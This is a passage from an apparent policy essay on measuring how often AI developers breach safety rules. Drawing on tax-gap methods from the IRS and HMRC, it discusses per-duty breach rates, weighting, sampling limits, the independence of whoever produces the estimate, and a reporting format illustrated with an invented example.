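Even the bottom of the sampling range, 34%, is more than three times the 10% in the public record. If the auditors' findings were sound, an outsider could conclude that the public record was badly misleading, even without knowing whether a third or four fifths of the models were in breach. The table also shows that the high end of the range depends mostly on the declared models, of which auditors examined only 10. Spending more money on auditing them would narrow the range faster than spending it on a search for the last few unlisted models.

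### Breaches have no common currency

A tax authority can add a plumber's unreported cash to a bank's disputed deduction because both are measured in money. GAO explains that the IRS also subtracts overstated tax from understated tax to calculate the gross tax gap. An AI regulator shouldn't make a similar subtraction, because one developer's precautionary safeguards don't make up for another's missing ones.

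In the example, 53% of models have at least one breach, but this figure gives a report published a week late the same weight as a missing safeguard against biological weapons. The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each duty. Suppose the rules require an on-time report and a set of safeguards for every model they cover. Of the 7.5 declared models in breach, 5 had late reports and 2.5 lacked safeguards, while the 17.5 undeclared crossings had neither an on-time report nor safeguards. The breach rate is then 22.5 out of 47.5 (47%) for reports and 20 out of 47.5 (42%) for safeguards.

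A regulator that wants a single number could weight each duty by its importance:

weighted rate = total weight of the duties not met / total weight of the duties owed

The example's weighted rate is 43% if safeguards count ten times as much as reports and 45% if they count equally. The difference is small because most of the models in breach lack both. The weights matter much more when comparing companies. With a weight of ten for safeguards, a developer with one missing safeguard looks as bad as a developer with ten late reports. With a weight of five, the developer with the late reports looks twice as bad, and with a weight of twenty, the developer with the missing safeguard does.

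Market prices can't determine the right weights. Weighting by expected harm would require knowing the probability that a missing safeguard leads to a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Weights could instead start from legal penalties. In New York, the fine for a filing 30 days late could reach $30,000, 3% of the maximum for a first violation of the safety rules. But legislators set fines partly by what companies can pay and what will pass, so the ratio doesn't measure danger.

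Weighting also makes an estimate less precise. With about 330 random audits, HMRC should know the share of small companies with understated returns to within about 5 percentage points. Its estimate of the missing tax is much less precise, because a few companies hide far more than the rest. If a few AI breaches were far more serious than the others, a sample of 20 or 30 models could easily contain none of them. It is safer to publish the separate rates first and add a weighted rate only with its weights shown, so that readers can substitute their own.

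### Few developers and old data

One AI company can noticeably change the overall breach rate, whereas one person's return has little effect on a national tax gap. If one developer accounted for 10 of the example's 25 breaches and then corrected them all, the rate would fall from 53% to 32%, even if no other developer improved. A regulator should therefore also report how many developers had at least one breach, and how much leaving out the largest developer changes the rate.

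A small sample also limits how much detail an estimate can give. Carelessness, error and evasion each call for a different response, but TaxWatch says HMRC's sample is too small to divide the small-business tax gap among them. An AI regulator with three findings couldn't tell whether developers mostly conceal crossings or misjudge them.

Projecting old results forward would work even worse for AI than for tax. The IRS based its 2022 figure, published in October 2024, on returns for years that had ended about eight years earlier. Eight years ago, no AI developer had a safety framework. If auditors haven't finished this year's work, the regulator should publish the older rate with its date rather than present it as a finding about current models.

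### Who should produce the estimate

An agency that enforces the rules has an interest in the result, because a high non-compliance rate can make its enforcement look like a failure or help it argue for a bigger budget. The New York State Comptroller, for example, found far more potential problems in employers' posted bias audits than the city agency that enforces the hiring law.

Tax agencies mostly estimate their own tax gaps. HMRC does, and TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) calls the result a key measure of the agency's performance and says the government's spending plans depend unusually heavily on reducing it. HMRC has limited freedom to produce a flattering estimate because it publishes to a schedule, explains its revisions and follows the official code of practice for statistics, and because an outside regulator checks its work. The Office for Statistics Regulation's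 *Compliance check of measuring tax gaps statistics* praised HMRC's choice of data and its explanation of their limits, but told it where it could make the figures more trustworthy.

The American arrangement has proved more fragile. The IRS had committed to yearly updates, but the one due in late 2025 still hadn't appeared by mid-2026, while the agency's head, Frank Bisignano, reviewed how much of the tax gap was "addressable". Johnson, who set up a research programme at the agency, accepts that a review may be justified but argues that it shouldn't delay publication and that the staff who make the estimates need professional independence. It is reasonable to ask which part of the gap the IRS can address, but if that part replaced the full gap as the headline figure, the reported gap could shrink without anyone paying more tax.

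For AI, a statistical office or public auditor that doesn't enforce the safety rules would be a better choice to produce the estimate. It would need legal access to the audit results, a publication date set in advance, and the power to publish without approval from the regulator or the developers. Developers could check a draft for trade secrets but couldn't choose the method.

### A format for reporting an estimate

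Whoever produces the estimate, a reader needs five pieces of information to interpret it. The invented example would look like this:

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of breach | Whose reading of which text, and what counts as one breach | Assessors with full access apply the text in force at the time; each model counts once |
| List | How many models are on it, and how many may be missing | 92 known models, 30 of them declared; about 8 unlisted, possibly 0 to 18 |
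| Sample | How auditors chose models, how many they examined, refusals and findings in each group | Random draws; 2 breaches in 10 declared models and 3 in 20 undeclared ones; no refusals |
| Detection rate | The rate for each kind of breach, where it comes from, and false alarms | 80% for unmet duties and 60% for crossings, both assumed; no false alarms |
| Range | The central estimate, sampling error, and the effect of other assumptions | 53%; 34% to 82% from sampling alone; 46% to 65% from varying precautionary declarations, unlisted models or detection one at a time |

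The raw findings matter most, because anyone who doubts the 60% detection rate can recalculate with another. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) shows why that may be necessary. HMRC had adjusted its audit results for missed non-compliance since it began publishing tax gap figures, but it did not set out a plan to develop UK-specific multipliers until 2020.

The report should also give the number of breaches in each group. For example, the Australian Taxation Office's *Latest estimate and trends* attributes 70% of the gross gap for small businesses to omitted income and 8% to people outside the tax system. In the invented example, unlisted models also account for 8% of the breaches, or 2 of 25. A reader who saw only the total of 53% wouldn't know that those 2 are assumed and that no auditor has examined the models involved.

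When the method changes, the regulator should recalculate earlier years and publish the old and new figures side by side, as HMRC does. If the detection rate for crossings turned out to be 40% instead of 60%, the example's estimate would rise from 53% to 60%. Without recalculated figures for earlier years, readers could mistake this correction for a decline in compliance.
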